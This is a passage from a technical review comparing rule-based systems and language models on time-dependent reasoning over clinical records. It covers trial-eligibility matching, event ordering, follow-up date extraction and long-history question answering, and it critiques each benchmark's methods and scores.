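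Other rule-based systems scored close to the winners. Shi, Graves and Hurdle placed ninth with a score of 0.89, using a general-purpose pipeline (*A generic rule-based system for clinical trial patient selection*, 2019). Karystianis, Florez-Vargas and colleagues placed seventh with 0.891, using 288 rules and 14 dictionaries that they wrote in three weeks (*A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials*, 2019).

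Most of these programs handled time crudely. Oleynik and colleagues used patterns that cancelled a match when nearby words pointed to the distant past, as in "STEMI in 2008" (STEMI is a type of heart attack). Karystianis and colleagues relied on the date at the top of each note. They treated anything mentioned in the latest note as recent, along with anything in an older note dated within the time limit. The Cardiff system searched only the notes dated within the limit. The two methods that rely on note dates have the same weakness as the date filter on the six-line record, because a recent note can describe an old event.

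### GPT-4 on the same patients

In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the task "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples. Each prompt contained one note, the definitions of all 13 criteria and the date of the patient's latest note, which the model was to treat as today's date. Ordinary code then combined the answers from each patient's notes. For most criteria, one "met" answer was enough. For the three with a time limit, the code used the answer from the most recent note within that limit.

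GPT-4 scored 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the 2018 winners. Converting the published scores for each criterion into numbers of patients makes it possible to compare the methods on time limits alone.

| Method | Supplement in past two months (correct of 86) | Heart attack in past six months (correct of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 44 | 78 |
| Rules of Oleynik and colleagues | 79 | 83 |
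| Rules of Karystianis and colleagues | 69 | 78 |
| Cardiff system, rules and machine learning | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-4, tested by Wornow and colleagues | 78 | 84 |

GPT-4 and the winning rules each got 162 of these 172 answers right. On heart attacks, GPT-4 found six of the eight patients and the rules found five, and neither wrongly flagged a patient. Eight patients are too few to show which is better, since GPT-4's true recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

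The rules of Karystianis and colleagues flagged none of the test patients, so they missed all eight who had had a recent heart attack. During development they had flagged 30 of the 202 patients, including all 18 who had had one, so the test result looks more like a software fault than a difficulty with language.

GPT-4's overall lead therefore came from criteria without a stated time limit. It got 1,037 of 1,118 answers right, and the winning rule-based system got 1,020. Compared with that system, GPT-4 classified seven more patients correctly on advanced coronary artery disease, six more on raised creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and six more on complications of diabetes, but seven fewer on abdominal surgery.

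The coronary disease criterion often requires combining information from different sentences. A patient meets it with at least two of four findings: two or more heart drugs, a past heart attack, current chest pain from the heart, and poor blood supply to the heart muscle. GPT-4 classified 75 patients correctly, compared with 68 for the rules. But the Cardiff system classified 76 correctly in 2018, so combining the findings did not require a large language model. GPT-4 also had to find at least two of them in a single note, because the code did not combine evidence from different notes.

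Wornow and colleagues also gave GPT-4 all of a patient's notes at once. It scored 0.90 when it judged all the criteria together and 0.92 when it judged them one at a time, at nearly six times the cost of the note-by-note method. Two clinicians reviewed the model's written reasons from the one-at-a-time runs and found that its most common errors included using outdated drugs and laboratory values when several notes mentioned them. Splitting the notes and using code to choose among them by date avoids some of these errors.

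The definitions in the prompt made more difference than the choice between rules and GPT-4. With the contest's original definitions, GPT-4 scored only 0.85. For each criterion, the researchers then read the records of three development patients who met it and three who did not, and rewrote the definitions to match how the annotators had decided. The definition for supplements grew from one line to a paragraph, with instructions to be lenient and to always count multivitamins and calcium carbonate. The method needed no labelled examples in the prompt, but people still had to study labelled patient records, much as the rule writers had done.

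Much of this effort went into guessing what the annotators meant. The two medical experts who labelled the patients had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54, where 1 is perfect. With reference answers this uncertain, a two-point difference between methods is weak evidence that one reads the records better.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Match*, report a further improvement with a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B (2024), which they fine-tuned on the task. They give its macro-F1 as 0.86, against 0.81 for GPT-4, but the two figures may not be comparable. GPT-4's 0.81 is an average over the 13 criteria, so a rare criterion counts as much as a common one. Li and colleagues define their score as the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met", and don't mention averaging over criteria. If they pooled the criteria, the right comparison is GPT-4's 0.93, and the small model did worse.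 Its lower precision (0.84 against 0.91) and recall (0.83 against 0.92) also suggest that it did worse. Their data table also lists 202 patients, the size of the development group, instead of the 86 test patients.

### Before, after and overlap

Checking a time limit requires comparing one event with a fixed date, while questions about order require comparing events with each other. Researchers usually study event order through temporal relation extraction. A program marks the events in a text, such as an operation or a symptom, and the time expressions, such as "in June", then labels pairs of them with relations such as "before", "after" and "overlap".

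Suppose a note says "Docetaxel started on 11 March 2019. A scan in June showed a smaller tumour and mastectomy followed." The start of docetaxel overlaps with 11 March 2019, the scan overlaps with June, and the scan comes before the mastectomy. Each of these links is within a single sentence. The link from docetaxel to the scan spans two sentences, and a program can work it out only by assuming that June means June 2019. No words connect docetaxel to the mastectomy, but the program can infer their order from the other links.

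The number of possible links grows quickly. A text with *n* events has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of events, so 50 events make 1,225 pairs. A program that judges each pair separately can also contradict itself, for example by putting docetaxel before the scan, the scan before the mastectomy and the mastectomy before docetaxel. Many systems therefore add a step that looks for one consistent order.

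Small error rates add up when an answer depends on several links between events. To recognise neoadjuvant therapy, a program must place the diagnosis before the drug and the drug before the operation. If it gets 80% of links right and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 64% of the time.

The standard public test is the 2012 i2b2 (later n2c2) challenge, which used hospital discharge summaries. Finding the events was already fairly easy then. *Combining data augmentation and domain information with TENER model for Clinical Event Detection* reports that the best team located events with an F1 of 0.92 and gave 86% of them the right type. Linking events is harder, even for people, as the low agreement between the German medical students showed.

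*Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how well encoders and decoders learn the links in the 2012 data. An encoder reads the whole passage in both directions and is usually trained to assign labels. A decoder, the type of model behind most chatbots, predicts text one token at a time. The encoders tested were two sizes of GatorTron, which was trained on clinical text, and the decoders were Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and the medical model MeLLaMA-13B.

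They also compared four ways of adapting each model:

- Standard fine-tuning trains the model directly on labelled pairs.
- Hard prompting puts each pair into a sentence written in ordinary words, so that the task resembles the text the model already knows.
- Soft prompting adds trainable numbers to the input in place of written instructions.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's own parameters and trains small additions to them.

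A table of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves these fixed and trains two smaller tables, one with 4,096 rows and *r* columns and one with *r* rows and 4,096 columns, then adds their product to the original. With *r* = 16, the two tables together have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% of the number in the original.

Hard prompting consistently did better than standard fine-tuning, and soft prompting did poorly. With the full training data, the decoders were the most accurate and exceeded the best earlier results on the 2012 set. With only one training example, the GatorTron encoders were more accurate and more stable. A hospital with only a handful of labelled notes of its own may therefore do better with an encoder trained on clinical text than with a decoder such as Llama or MeLLaMA. The study did not test the much larger models that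 people now use without further training, so it does not show whether such a hospital needs to train a model at all.

### Putting symptoms in order

Doctors usually want a single timeline rather than many separate links between events. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test for this, built from reports to the American system that collects suspected side effects of vaccines. The test contains 3,166 reports about three COVID-19 vaccines, each describing symptoms that appeared one after another. A typical report is about 100 words long and lists six or seven symptoms. The program receives the report and the list of symptoms, and must sort the symptoms into stages from earliest to latest, with symptoms that began together in the same stage.

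In one example from the paper, the reference timeline is insomnia, then a muscle disorder, then shingles, then memory loss. On its first attempt, GPT-4.1 (2025) put shingles and memory loss in the same stage. Exact match, the strictest measure, gives the model's timeline no credit because one stage is wrong. Another measure is the longest unbroken run of correct stages, which here is two out of four.

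The third measure, Kendall's tau-b, compares every pair of symptoms:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_G)(C + D + T_P)}}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* the number in reverse order. *T*ɢ counts the pairs that share a stage only in the reference timeline, and *T*ᴘ those that share one only in the program's answer. Four symptoms make six pairs. GPT-4.1 put five in the right order, reversed none and wrongly put the two symptoms of the sixth in the same stage, so tau-b is 5 divided by the square root of 5 × 6, or 0.91. Scores range from −1 for a completely reversed timeline to 1 for a perfect one.

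The best result was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which got 40.4% of the timelines exactly right in a single pass, with an average tau-b of 0.59. The models tended to produce too few stages, merging symptoms that had begun at different times. If a timeline merges fever and rash into one stage, it cannot show which came first.

The test is hard partly because many reports give few dates. The reference answers are less independent than they should be, because GPT-4o mini drafted the timelines before two annotators with a background in medical text analysis reviewed them. The annotators kept 80% unchanged, corrected 9% and threw out 11% as too ambiguous. They agreed with each other on 93% of the reports, but they may have accepted plausible drafts that they would not have written themselves. Removing the ambiguous reports probably also made the test easier.

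### "MRI in two weeks"

*Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tests whether programs can turn an instruction such as "MRI brain in two weeks" into the examination name and date needed to book it. It uses 2,000 synthetic outpatient notes, each with up to two planned examinations or appointments from a list of 28. Many notes also mention past events, included to test whether a program would choose the wrong time.

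In their own system, BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical papers, marks the examinations and the time phrases. A second trained component links each examination to its time phrase or to none, and ordinary code then converts the phrase into a number of days after the visit. The researchers compared this hybrid with two language models that wrote out the examination and the date directly: GPT-4o-mini (2024), which was given no examples, and Llama-3-8B (2024), which was fine-tuned on the same training notes as the hybrid. The table shows F1 on 259 test notes.

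| Method | Right examination | Right number of days | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.511 | 0.510 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.963 | 0.530 | 0.528 |

The language models nearly always named the right examination but got the date right only about half the time. Results were similar on another 259 notes with types of examination absent from the training notes. On those notes, the hybrid scored 0.986 for the examination and date together.

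The scores suggest that the errors were almost entirely in the dates themselves, though Laufer and colleagues blame both the linking of examinations to times and the arithmetic. If a model had swapped the dates of an MRI and a blood test, only the score in the last column would fall, because both dates would still count as right in the middle column. The two columns are practically the same for both models, so the models hardly ever mixed up two planned examinations. They may sometimes have linked an examination to a time in the patient's past, which would lower both scores.

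Some of the errors were plainly arithmetic. For "in approximately two months", GPT-4o-mini gave a date 304 days before the visit instead of about 61 days after it. That is a year too early, so the model apparently got the day and month right but did not advance the year. Llama-3-8B converted "ten mos" to 182 days, which is about six months.

Other errors may come from the scoring. The reference answers count every month as 30 days, so "in two months" means exactly 60 days, but two calendar months are almost never that long. If a doctor sees a patient on 10 March and wants an MRI in two months, most people would write 10 May, which is 61 days later, so it is scored as wrong. The hybrid's code uses the same 30-day rule, so it can never lose points this way.

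The paper does not report how many of the phrases were in months. The convention cannot explain all the errors, because Llama-3-8B was presumably trained on dates that followed it and still got about half of them wrong. On average, its dates were 21 days off for familiar examinations and GPT-4o-mini's were 24 days off. A few very large errors, such as a wrong year, can greatly increase such averages. A score that allowed an error of a day or two per month would have shown how often the models made errors large enough to matter.

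The notes were also much tidier than real ones. The researchers checked 20 real transcribed outpatient notes and found 48 follow-up instructions. Only 19 asked for an examination at a stated time, the kind of instruction the hybrid lists. The other 29 included changes of drug dose, appointments with no named procedure, and instructions to return if symptoms got worse. The hybrid's near-perfect score therefore applies only to a kind of instruction that made up about 40% of this sample.

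### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code

Even with these reservations, dividing the work makes sense, since computers have subtracted dates reliably for decades. The same division would suit the six-line record. A language model would read the notes and return one row for each event:

| Event | Tumour | Words in the note | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Right breast | "Right breast: ductal carcinoma" | 20 February 2019 |
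| Docetaxel started | Right breast | "Docetaxel started" | 11 March 2019 |
| Mastectomy | Right breast | "Right mastectomy" | 15 July 2019 |

A short program would then compare the three dates with one another and with 2015. The model doesn't have to interpret "neoadjuvant" or compare a year with 2015, which several small models in the Finnish study did badly. If someone later wants treatment since 2018 instead, they can change the program without running the model again.

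This design also makes mistakes easier to trace. When a language model returns only "yes", a reviewer has to reread the record to find out why. With a table of events, the reviewer can see whether the model missed the operation, gave it the wrong date or assigned the drug to the wrong tumour. Laufer and colleagues say the same of their own system, where every wrong date comes from a wrong phrase, a wrong link or a wrong conversion.

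However, code cannot correct a model's misreading of the record. In the table above, the word "docetaxel" does not show which tumour the drug was for, so the model has to infer it. If the model wrongly assigns docetaxel to the 2012 cancer, the program will compare the wrong dates without reporting an error. Converting phrases into dates also has the same weaknesses as date taggers, including mistakes on copied text.

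A language model can also do the arithmetic by calling a calculator or running a few lines of code. Laufer and colleagues expect that this would give it most of their hybrid's advantage. Their comparison therefore supports doing date arithmetic outside the model's written answer, but it does not support choosing BioBERT over a larger model to read the text.

### Having a checker send the answer back

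In CRAFT, another combined design, one language model proposes a timeline of symptoms. Plain code puts the timeline into a standard format, and a checker then scores it from 0 to 5. If the score is below 3, the checker explains what is wrong and the model tries again, up to four times. The checker is also a language model, which follows a list of written criteria, so it can misread the report too.

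The table shows the percentage of timelines that matched the reference exactly. The middle column gives the results after code tidied the format but before the model received any feedback.

| Model | One pass, no formatting or checker | One pass, with formatting | Up to four passes, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.7 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
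| MedGemma-27B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited from the feedback. Llama and MedGemma improved by six or seven points before receiving any, so nearly all their gain must come from the formatting code. He et al. attribute the gain to the checker's first round of feedback, but a model that stops after one pass receives no feedback. Claude did slightly worse with the checker, and the researchers suggest that repeated revision damaged nearly correct answers.

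A better first prompt helped about as much as the checker. With a different opening prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 34.9% in a single pass, almost the same as after the full process. Claude reached 40.4%, the best result in the paper, but fell to 35.7% when it revised in response to a checker that seemed stricter.

A timeline could also easily pass without getting the order right. Three of the five points are enough to pass, and a timeline gets one each for having a valid format that runs from earliest to latest, using every symptom exactly once, and putting symptoms that the report doesn't mention in a separate final group. The other two points cover which symptoms began together and whether the stages follow the report. In the shingles example, the checker gave the fully correct timeline 3 out of 5.

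Ordinary code could enforce some of these constraints with certainty, such as that every symptom appears once, that no treatment ends before it starts, and that the links between events don't form a loop. It would catch GPT-4o-mini's appointment 304 days before the visit, because a planned examination cannot be in the past, but it would miss an MRI planned for six months ahead instead of ten, because both dates are possible. Finding that kind of error requires a person or another model to check the note.

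### Short notes and public data

The texts in these test sets are far shorter than real records. Wornow and colleagues give the average length in the 2018 set as 2,711 words. This must be the total for one patient, since GPT-4 used only about 8,000 tokens per patient for all the notes, the instructions and its reply. The vaccine reports are about 100 words long, and the synthetic outpatient notes are under 2,000 characters. The notes available to American emergency doctors are typically about twenty times as long as those in the 2018 set. Good scores on the public sets don't show whether a program can find the relevant note among hundreds or detect that a later one corrects it.

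The organisers also limited the test data in ways that make scoring cleaner but remove decisions that a hospital's program would have to make. Every patient in the 2018 set has diabetes and between two and five notes. The vaccine test supplies a complete list of symptoms and leaves out reports with no sequence of events, so a model never has to detect that a report has none. No outpatient note contains more than two planned examinations.

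Language models may also have been trained on public test data. The reports of vaccine side effects are free to download, and those in the test date from 2021 to 2024, so the training data of newer models may well include them. The reference timelines were published only in 2026, so the models can hardly have memorised the answers, but they may still interpret reports from their training data more easily. GPT-4o-mini wrote the outpatient notes and was then one of the models tested on them, which could have favoured it, but it had no visible advantage and still got nearly half the dates wrong.

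It is harder to judge whether GPT-4's training data included the 2018 set. The notes and labels had been available to researchers for years before the GPT-4 test, and Oleynik and colleagues put their rules, which include phrases from the development notes, on a public website. None of this shows that GPT-4 was trained on the notes or labels. Its low score with the original definitions is some evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the labels would have scored well without better definitions. A fairer test would use new notes that have never left the hospital, as the Finnish researchers did, but then nobody else could repeat it on the same text.

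## Experiments that change what the model is shown

A model can give a wrong answer because it never received the relevant passage or because it misread the passage. Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking the same model the same questions and changing only the text supplied. In the experiments so far, a few well-chosen passages usually worked better than a whole record when the answer was in one place, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the answer depended on the order of events or on several hospital stays.

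### 400 questions with eight different inputs

*ClinicalBench* has 400 questions about 43 patients at a Boston hospital, 32 with two admissions and 11 with one. Half the questions are about assertion status, mostly negation. The other half are about time: the order of two events, how long something lasted, whether a condition is current, whether the patient had it in the past, and what changed between admissions. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician and the paper's only author, also built EpiKG, the retrieval system being tested, and founded a company that is exploring EpiKG's use.

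EpiKG converts a patient's notes into a graph of linked facts about conditions, drugs and admissions. It uses 122 trigger patterns, in the style of NegEx and ConText, to give each fact an assertion label, and also tags each fact as past, current or future. It can then select which facts to fetch based on the type of question ("routing" in the paper). For a question about change, it compares the facts from two admissions and lists what is new, gone or the same. For a question about the current state, it keeps only facts that are tagged as current or have no end date.

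Stinard gave Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) the questions with eight different inputs. In one version of routing, a simple program guessed the type of question from its wording. In the other, EpiKG received the correct type from the test's list of categories, an advantage it would not have in a hospital. The table shows the percentage of answers that a keyword-matching program marked as correct. This program is crude and favours some styles of answer.

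| Input | All 400 | Negation (110) | Sequence (40) | Current state (50) | Historical (50) | Duration (30) | Change (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no record | 21.8 | 44.5 | 7.5 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 |
| Passages chosen by shared words | 52.0 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Passages chosen by similar meaning | 50.8 | 76.4 | 45.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
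| Passages and graph, no labels | 50.0 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| Passages and graph, with labels | 46.2 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Labels and routing, type guessed | 60.2 | 75.5 | 55.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Labels and routing, type known | 68.5 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 96.7 |
| All notes | 59.2 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 18.0 | 62.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |

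Giving the model any part of the record produced the largest gain. Without the record, it still got 44.5% of the negation questions right, so a score of 70% or 80% on those questions is less impressive than it looks. The two ordinary search methods did about equally well, and adding a graph without labels made no difference overall.

### Labels that helped with negation and hurt with time

Adding assertion labels to the graph raised accuracy on negation from 66.4% to 89.1%, but lowered it on sequence from 55% to 10% and on past conditions from 42% to 12%. On sequence, 19 answers changed from right to wrong and one changed from wrong to right, a far larger imbalance than chance would explain.

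According to *ClinicalBench*, the labels distracted the model from the question. When asked which of two events came first, it listed whether each was present or absent. Where a note mentioned a "history of depression", the model treated the depression as over, although doctors also use that phrase for continuing conditions. Routing restored 83 of the 95 correct answers lost when the labels were added. The paper concludes that labels are useful only if retrieval matches the type of question.

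The detailed results don't support that explanation well. EpiKG has no special route for sequence questions, which use the same general search of the graph with or without routing, yet accuracy on them rose from 10% to between 55% and 62.5%. The program that guessed question types recognised none of the 50 historical questions, but the model still answered 60% of them correctly, the same as when the type was known. The program recognised only a third of the current-state questions, but accuracy on them fell by just four points.

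Something besides the routing must have changed, most likely the prompt, because the routed version uses a separate template for each type of question. A template that leads the model to state an order would also help answers pass the grader, which requires words such as "first" or "before" in answers about sequence. If the prompt is the cause, the result mainly shows that a list of correct labels can make answers worse when the prompt doesn't make clear what to do with them.

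Giving EpiKG the question type made a clear difference only for questions about change. The model answered 29 of those 30 questions correctly when EpiKG was given the type and nine when it inferred the type, which accounts for 20 of the 33 correct answers separating the two versions. Stinard left the change questions out of the main keyword comparison because their reference answers are unreliable. Without them and eight other faulty questions, routing with inferred types beat the search by similar meaning by 8.8 points.

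Small differences in the table are not worth interpreting. EpiKG processes questions about negation, sequence and duration the same way whether it is given the question type or predicts it, but scores on these questions still differ by six to eight points between the two versions. The questions and answers are public, so other groups can regrade the answers, but they can't rerun EpiKG because Stinard has not released its code.

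A smaller test in the same paper also suggests that the graph adds little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) answered 144 questions about six patients, and another language model graded the answers. The average score was 73% with only the latest note and 85% with passages chosen from all the notes. Adding the labelled graph to those passages raised the score by another 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

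### All the notes at once

The notes of these patients fit into Opus's context window, so Stinard could also supply them in full, in date order. The model then got 237 of the 400 questions right, only four fewer than with routing and guessed types. But it did much worse on current-state questions, scoring 18% with all the notes compared with 70% with routing and known types. On the other 350 questions, it scored 65% with all the notes and 59% with routing and guessed types.

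*ClinicalBench* attributes the 18% to the model having to work out which statements in a long record are negated, outdated or about a relative while also answering the question. That is plausible for a record in which a drug appears in one admission and a doctor stops it in the next. Adding the full notes to the routed facts also lowered the score to 24%, perhaps because the extra text made the useful facts harder to pick out.

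But 18% is also lower than the 26% the model scored with no record, and it's hard to see how reading the notes could be worse than guessing. The grader accepts an answer about the current state if it contains a word such as "current" or "active", whether or not the answer is correct, and routed answers tend to repeat such words. With only the discharge summary, the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B (2025) scored 56% on these questions and Opus 14%, which looks more like a difference in phrasing than in reading. The 52-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Opus can't tell current conditions from past ones in a full record.

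The sequence result is more relevant to questions such as whether chemotherapy came before surgery. The model got 33 of 40 right with all the notes and 24 with the better of the two search methods. A question about order needs both events, and a search that returns only a few passages may miss one. The six-line record contains both dates, but a search for "neoadjuvant therapy" would probably rank the 2021 note first, because it contains the phrase, and could leave out the docetaxel entry or the operation.

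### Whether language models also lean on matching words

A language model that reads the whole record can still depend on shared wording to find the right sentence. Most tests of long texts can't detect this, because the question repeats words from the sentence that answers it. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, 2025) removes this overlap. It hides one sentence about a fictional character in a long stretch of unrelated book text. If the hidden sentence is that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, the question might be who has been to Paris. Harder questions, such as who has been to France, require two steps of knowledge.

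In texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B (2024) correctly answered 98.5% of questions that shared words with the hidden sentence. Without shared words, it correctly answered 56.2% of the one-step questions and 25.9% of the two-step questions. Text length alone therefore does not explain the lower scores.

Other models also did much worse in long texts. GPT-4o (2024), one of the best, fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The abstract of *NoLiMa* reports that eleven models fell below half of their short-text scores. It attributes the decline to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that weighs how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Without a literal match, the relevant tokens are harder to pick out among thousands of others. Models that wrote out their reasoning also did poorly.

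Small models still had the problem in November 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that as the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the score of Qwen3-4B (2025) fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on QA-1, a more ordinary question-answering test. Changing how the models handle the position of words raised the NoLiMa score of the larger Qwen2.5-7B (2024) from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, but the modified model still scored only 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. These are very small models, so the figures don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

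In *UNREAL* (2026), the model always received the passage with the answer, together with other passages. Passages that a search had picked as similar to the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more were added. In a patient's record, the equivalent would be notes about the 2012 cancer when the question is about the one in 2019. Notes about both use the same words for the same disease, so a search will return both, and the model has to tell them apart by date.

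*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NoLiMa texts to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence they relied on. The citations help distinguish failures to find the sentence from failures to understand it, and the paper concludes that the main limit is finding it.

The neoadjuvant question would make a good clinical version of NoLiMa. Researchers could prepare two copies of each record, one in which a doctor has written "neoadjuvant" and one that contains only the drug, the operation and their dates. Any drop in accuracy from the first copy to the second would show how much a model depends on the word. None of the clinical comparisons described so far separates these two kinds of record. The Finnish study, for example, does not report how many of its records contained the term.

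ClinicalBench probably overstates how well word matching would work in practice. Its questions came from the same charts that the model searched, so they are likely to reuse the charts' wording. This may be why the search by shared words did as well as the search by similar meaning. If a doctor asked about "kidney trouble" and the notes mentioned only "raised creatinine", a word-based search would have far fewer words to match.

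### Whole histories or selected passages

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) covers much longer histories than ClinicalBench. A language model turned the records of 100 patients into conversations between doctor and patient, one for each hospital admission. The average history has about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens. Some questions need evidence from only one admission. Others, such as how a condition progressed or how often something happened, need evidence from at least two. A third group has no answer in the record, and the correct response is to say so.

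When GPT-5.1 (2025) was given each full history, it correctly answered 88.4% of the questions about one admission but only 39.9% of those about several. It recognised 90.2% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Every other model tested also did worse on questions about several admissions than on those about one. Qwen3.5-27B (2026), for example, scored 80.8% for one admission and 31.3% for several.

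Part of that gap may be due to caution rather than poor reading. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 44.6% on questions that span admissions, better than both Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.1, but it recognised only 39% of the unanswerable questions of that kind, while the two larger models recognised over 90%. A model that readily replies "not answerable" will do well on unanswerable questions but lose points on hard answerable ones.

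The researchers also compared giving the Gemma 3 models (2025) the whole history with giving them retrieved passages. Gemma3-27B got 33.9% of the answerable questions right with the whole history, 37.5% with passages chosen by meaning and 41.3% with passages chosen by shared words. The whole-history version was at a disadvantage because some of the longest histories exceeded the model's context window. As in ClinicalBench, the questions came from the text, which favours a search by shared words.

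*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, October 2026) reports a fuller comparison on 1,000 of these questions. It tested four small models from 2023 to 2025 with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GLM-4-9B. The models received either the whole history or an input limited to 7,000 tokens. The limited inputs were the most recent admissions, passages similar to the question, short facts that a language model had extracted beforehand, or a mixture of passages and facts.

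The models averaged 63.1% on answerable questions when given the mixture and 44.8% when given the whole history. Most of that difference is due to a technical failure in which Mistral, given whole histories, produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions. The researchers counted the rest as wrong, so the table also gives averages without Mistral.

| Input | Answerable, four models (%) | Answerable, without Mistral (%) | Unanswerable, without Mistral (%) |
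|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 44.8 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| Most recent admissions | 44.3 | 40.2 | 21.2 |
| Similar passages | 61.9 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Extracted facts | 50.2 | 47.7 | 23.9 |
| Passages and facts | 63.1 | 61.8 | 25.4 |

Without Mistral, the mixture's lead over the whole history shrinks from 18 points to about four. Qwen3-8B accepted only 32,000 tokens, so it often received an incomplete history. Llama and GLM-4 had much larger context windows, which makes them the fairest test. On questions about one admission, the mixture beat the whole history by about six points for each of them. On questions about several admissions, the two inputs scored almost the same, at 53.6% and 54.1% for GLM-4 and 44.8% and 45.2% for Llama. Retrieval removes irrelevant text, but it can also remove a fact needed for a comparison, and for these questions the two effects seem to cancel out.

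Both studies used language models to grade the answers, and the scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. Averaged over the same three types of question, the tiny Llama-3.2-3B scored higher in this study than GPT-5.1 did in *MedLoCoMo*, which is unlikely to reflect real ability. The two judges that Akinrele and colleagues used agreed on only 79% of answers. The 39.9% for GPT-5.1 is therefore not a reliable measure of how often it is right. The drop in its score from one admission to several is more informative, because the same judge graded both.

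Giving a model only the latest notes takes less compute but risks leaving out older evidence. With this input, Qwen3-8B answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence was in the last few admissions, but only 36.1% when it was more than 20 admissions back. The mixture scored 61.1% on those distant questions. Accuracy may drop less with real notes, because doctors copy old facts forward. Cahoon and colleagues allowed for this at Stanford by measuring the distance to the most recent mention of each fact rather than the first.

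The three models did badly on unanswerable questions with every input. Even with the best input, they answered as if a false premise were true about three times in four. Someone who asks such a model why a patient stopped tamoxifen may get a reason even if the patient never took it. GPT-5.1 did far better, so the weakness probably comes more from the models' small size than from the choice of input.

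*ObGynLongBench* (2026) comes closest to separating how well models find evidence from how well they read it. It asks multiple-choice questions about Chinese obstetrics and gynaecology records from a single hospital. Models did well when given the relevant evidence directly but worse when given the record of a visit or the full history, and the drop was larger for longer and more complex records. Of the ways to give models access to the record, letting them run their own searches worked best.

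Repeated searching suits questions about the order of events, because the model can find a drug in the record and then search for an operation. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) uses a similar loop, in which the model checks after each search whether it has enough evidence and, if not, writes a new query for one missing item. It beat the strongest other methods based on language models by an average of 10.8% in F1. However, the task was to predict outcomes such as readmission from coded events, not to answer questions about notes.

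EHR-RAG also ranks text partly by its date. A passage from time *t* gets the score

$$s = \max\left(e^{-(t_{\text{now}}-t)/a},\; e^{-(t-t_{\text{first}})/b}\right),$$

where *a* and *b* set how quickly the score falls with distance from the present and from the start of the record. This favours the newest and the oldest entries, on the theory that the onset of a disease and the latest events matter most for a prediction. It would work badly for the neoadjuvant question. If *a* and *b* are both one year, the 2012 diagnosis and the 2021 note in the six-line record each score 1, while the docetaxel entry of March 2019 scores only 0.08. The system combines this score with similarity to the question, but the word "docetaxel" isn't obviously similar to "neoadjuvant therapy" either. A date filter based on the question would be safer, provided it also kept later notes that describe events from that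 period.

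## Whether the same question gets the same answer

A language model can give a different answer about the same record when someone rewords the question, runs the same prompt again, or compresses or replaces the model. Researchers have tested each of these changes and also measured calibration. Rewording a question rarely changes the best models' answers, but most of their errors also persist, so asking again in different words doesn't reveal them.

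### Two wordings of the same questions

Saukkoriipi and colleagues worded each of their 21 questions in two ways and gave both versions to every model, with the same record and the same permitted answers. The last column of the table shows consistency, the share of questions that got the same answer both times, right or wrong.

| Method | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Accuracy, reworded (%) | Consistency (%) |
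|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1 | 94.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 | 80.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6 | 68.2 | 83.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4 | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| Word counting | 45.4 | 45.4 | 100 |

The word-counting program is perfectly consistent because it does not use the question, but more than half of its answers are wrong. A fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's answers are also wrong, despite a consistency of 94.2%.

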